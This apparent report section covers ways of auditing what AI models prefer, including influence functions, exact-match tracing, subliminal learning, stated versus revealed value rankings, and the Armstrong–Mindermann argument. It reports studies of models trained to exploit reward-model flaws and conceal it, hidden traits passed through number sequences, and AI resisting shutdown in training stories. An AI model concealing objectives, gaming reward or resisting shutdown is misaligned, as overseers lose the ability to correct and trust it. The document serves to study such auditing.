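Here *n* is the number of training examples. The vector *e* describes how the loss on the chosen example changes with each model parameter, and *g* describes how the output changes. The matrix *H* measures the curvature of the average loss. Where the curvature is high, removing one example changes the parameters only a little.

Take the corpus with 200 passages about shutdown, in which the AI resists in 150, and a model whose only parameter is *q*, the probability of resistance. Training sets *q* to 0.75. The output is *q* itself, so *g* is 1. For a passage showing resistance, *e* is −1/0.75 = −1.33, and *H* is 1/(0.75 × 0.25) = 5.33. The estimated effect of removing one such passage is

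(1/200) × (−1.33/5.33) = −0.00125.

Retraining would give 149/199, a change of −0.00126, so the estimate is very close. To estimate the effect of removing 75 such passages, the method adds up 75 small changes and predicts that *q* will fall to 65.6%, but retraining gives 60%. This error matters because developers' filters usually remove text in large groups.

Applying the formula to real networks introduces further errors. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, *H* has about 5 × 10^19 entries, so researchers must approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier.

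*TRAK* (2023), which introduced another attribution method, describes an accuracy test called fact tracing. Researchers fine-tune a model on a set of abstracts, identify the facts it gets right only after this training, and check whether the method retrieves the abstracts that express those facts. This shows whether the method finds relevant text, but it is weaker evidence that the method finds the text the model learned the fact from, because the model might piece a fact together from hints in several places.

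*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's output to trillions of tokens of training text by searching for matching text instead of estimating effects. It needs the output, the whole corpus and a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that follows. Because the list is sorted, finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes about 40 comparisons.

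*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Split the output into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, find the longest run of tokens that also appears in the corpus.
3. Adjust the ends so that no match breaks a word.
4. Discard any match that lies inside a longer one.

For an answer about the singer Celine Dion, for example, the procedure finds matches that include her date of birth and a sentence about her Eurovision victory. The program then retrieves documents that contain these matches and ranks them by relevance.

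OLMoTrace's matches are exact, but its top-ranked document may not be the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code in which the researchers had renamed variables and functions. The test scored each method by how high it ranked the true source. OLMoTrace scored higher than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but 30 to 45 percentage points lower on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke a match. Paraphrase should cause the same problem. If a model has learned an attitude to shutdown from many stories and expresses it in new words, an exact search may find nothing useful.

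An auditor who reads all the data can also miss what a model will learn from it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up. The researchers told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, which contained no references to cats. The second model sometimes answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

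Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers have also found it in small open models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. If that is right, developers who train the whole network may avoid the problem. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders cannot easily check whether this explanation holds for its models.

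Cloud and colleagues also found that the trait generally passed only between models with the same starting point. An auditor should therefore learn more from a record of which model produced the numbers than from the numbers themselves. The EU template has fields for the models used to generate synthetic data, so it could help even someone who never sees the dataset.

### What the finished system prefers

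An auditor can also test the system without examining its history. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome. Their method allows each utility to vary randomly from one answer to the next. If the average difference in utility between two outcomes equals the standard deviation of that difference, the method predicts that the model will choose the outcome with the higher average utility 84% of the time. The method fitted larger models' answers better. The estimated utilities also implied that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries much more than lives in others.

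Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in 2025 that forcing a choice can create such a ranking. They reported that the model tended to express indifference when it had a neutral option. Without one, a model with no preference still has to pick one of two answers, and a slight habit of wording can make its picks consistent.

A preference in the sense used here also has to guide what the system does. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) count *Utility Engineering* as a test of stated preferences only. They compared what models say they value with what they choose in 3,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but reporting this would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients.

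Another language model labelled each possible action with the values that support it, from a list of 16. Each choice counted as a win for the chosen action's values over the other action's values, and the researchers used these wins to rank the values, as chess federations rank players by their results. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 direct questions about which of two values mattered more.

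The correlation between stated and revealed rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Privacy ranked 14th in both models' stated rankings and first in their revealed rankings. With only 16 values, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically significant, so these figures are evidence that the two rankings are unrelated, but only weak evidence that they are opposed. If they are unrelated, an auditor can't use a questionnaire to learn which values the models favor in their choices.

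The revealed rankings were more consistent across contexts than the stated ones were across wordings. Among 28 models, those whose revealed rankings placed privacy higher tended to do better on a separate test of resistance to harmful requests (a correlation of 0.51), while those that placed care higher tended to do worse.

"Revealed" overstates this evidence, however, because it consists only of the models' answers about what they would do in a story. Chiu and colleagues also used a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write the dilemmas and assign the values, and they acknowledge that this may have built in that model's cultural biases. Human checkers agreed with most of the labels in a sample of 150 dilemmas.

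Neither kind of ranking has a correct answer to check it against. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic created a correct answer by planting an objective in a model. They trained the model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit.

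Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and found the objective by searching the data, testing the model's behaviour and examining the network's internal activity. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. Anthropic later gave the task to AI agents, which succeeded in 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many investigations, the rate rose to 42%.

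The exercise shows that an audit can uncover a concealed objective under favourable conditions. The teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents that described it. There would be no such documents for a preference that arose from millions of ordinary pages. One team's failure is also weak evidence of how much access an auditor needs, although it is what one would expect.

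### Preferences and mistakes look alike

All of these tests assume something about how a system turns preferences into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that observers cannot infer this assumption from behaviour alone. They divide a decision-maker into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the decision-maker's biases, errors and false beliefs. They then consider an observer who knows the entire policy, including what the decision-maker would do in situations that never arise, and tries to infer both parts from it.

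Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is.

The agent with the dogmatic prior presses the left button forever because it believes that stopping would send it to hell. An observer could correctly say that it wants as much reward as possible and has a false belief about the right button. But the same behaviour would come from an agent that likes the left button and plans perfectly, one that hates the left button and always does the opposite of what it wants, or one that wants nothing and presses by reflex. More observation cannot distinguish these four explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation. This ambiguity goes further than the exchange of probabilities for utilities, in which the agent still maximises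 expected utility correctly.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, which here, as in the universal prior, means the one with the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes matters worse. A planner and a reward function together determine the policy, so describing them can hardly take less information than describing the policy. The three false explanations need little or no more than that minimum, because each consists of the policy plus a short instruction, such as "reward whatever this policy does". A realistic explanation needs extra information to distinguish bias from desire, so the simplicity prior tends to favour the false ones.

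They add that reversing both the planner and the reward function of the true explanation gives one with the opposite preferences that is only slightly longer. This is less troubling than it sounds, because if the reversal adds 20 bits, a simplicity prior makes the reversed explanation about a million times less probable than the true one. But explanations that simply restate the policy are shorter than the true one, so the same prior cannot exclude them.

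This argument, like any based on program length, depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that it fails in a language designed to give the true explanation the shortest description, but choosing such a language would require already knowing which explanation is true.

The mathematics comes from work on machines that learn what people want, but it applies to any policy, including a language model's. An auditor who can examine an AI system's network has evidence beyond its behaviour. The auditor might find that the system compares the consequences of its actions, which would count against the reflex explanation, but would still have to justify treating one internal quantity as a desire and another as a forecast.

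Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which they cannot derive from observation. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. An auditor of an AI system should at least state their assumptions about how well the system plans, how far ahead it looks, and what it believes about its situation, including whether it is being tested.

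The values an audit infers from a model's choices depend on assumptions about how the model chooses. Suppose a model chooses privacy over care in 75% of dilemmas. A common assumption is that decision-makers choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(*βV*), where *V* is the option's value to them and *β* is how reliably they choose what they value more. If *β* is 1, privacy is worth ln 3 ≈ 1.10 more than care. If *β* is 0.5, it is worth 2.20 more. If the model protects privacy by reflex because a developer trained it to refuse certain requests, its choices are not evidence that it values privacy.

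### Which choices each method can reach

| Method | Prior | Scoring rule | Horizon | Stopping rule | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public documentation | Only if explicit | If the developer states the objective | If the developer states it | Seldom | Main sources, seldom the reasons |
| Retraining with one change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, cheaply from checkpoints | Yes |
| Influence functions | No | No | No | No | Approximate effect of each example |
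| OLMoTrace | No | No | No | No | Exact matches only |
| Tests of the finished system | Combined effect only | Combined effect only | Combined effect only | Combined effect only | Combined effect only |

Only retraining can isolate the effect of each of the five choices, and it is the method outsiders can least afford. Influence functions and OLMoTrace hold everything except the data fixed, so they cannot isolate the effects of the other choices. Tests of the finished system can reveal a problem but not which choice caused it. For example, a model might resist shutdown because of its corpus, its horizon or the checkpoint the developer kept.

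The prior is the hardest of the five choices to inspect. In planning software it may be a single number that anyone can read, but in a neural network it is implicit in the architecture, random starting weights and training method rather than written down as a list of probabilities. An auditor can retrain the network with a different architecture and see which answers change, but this compares two priors without showing what either one is.

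The time horizon can be just as hard to find when it is set outside the process the documents describe. A developer can truthfully report a discount factor of 0 for a forecaster, while the company introduces a longer horizon by keeping whichever version did best last quarter. To find that horizon, an auditor would need records of how people chose between versions, which a summary of training content does not include.
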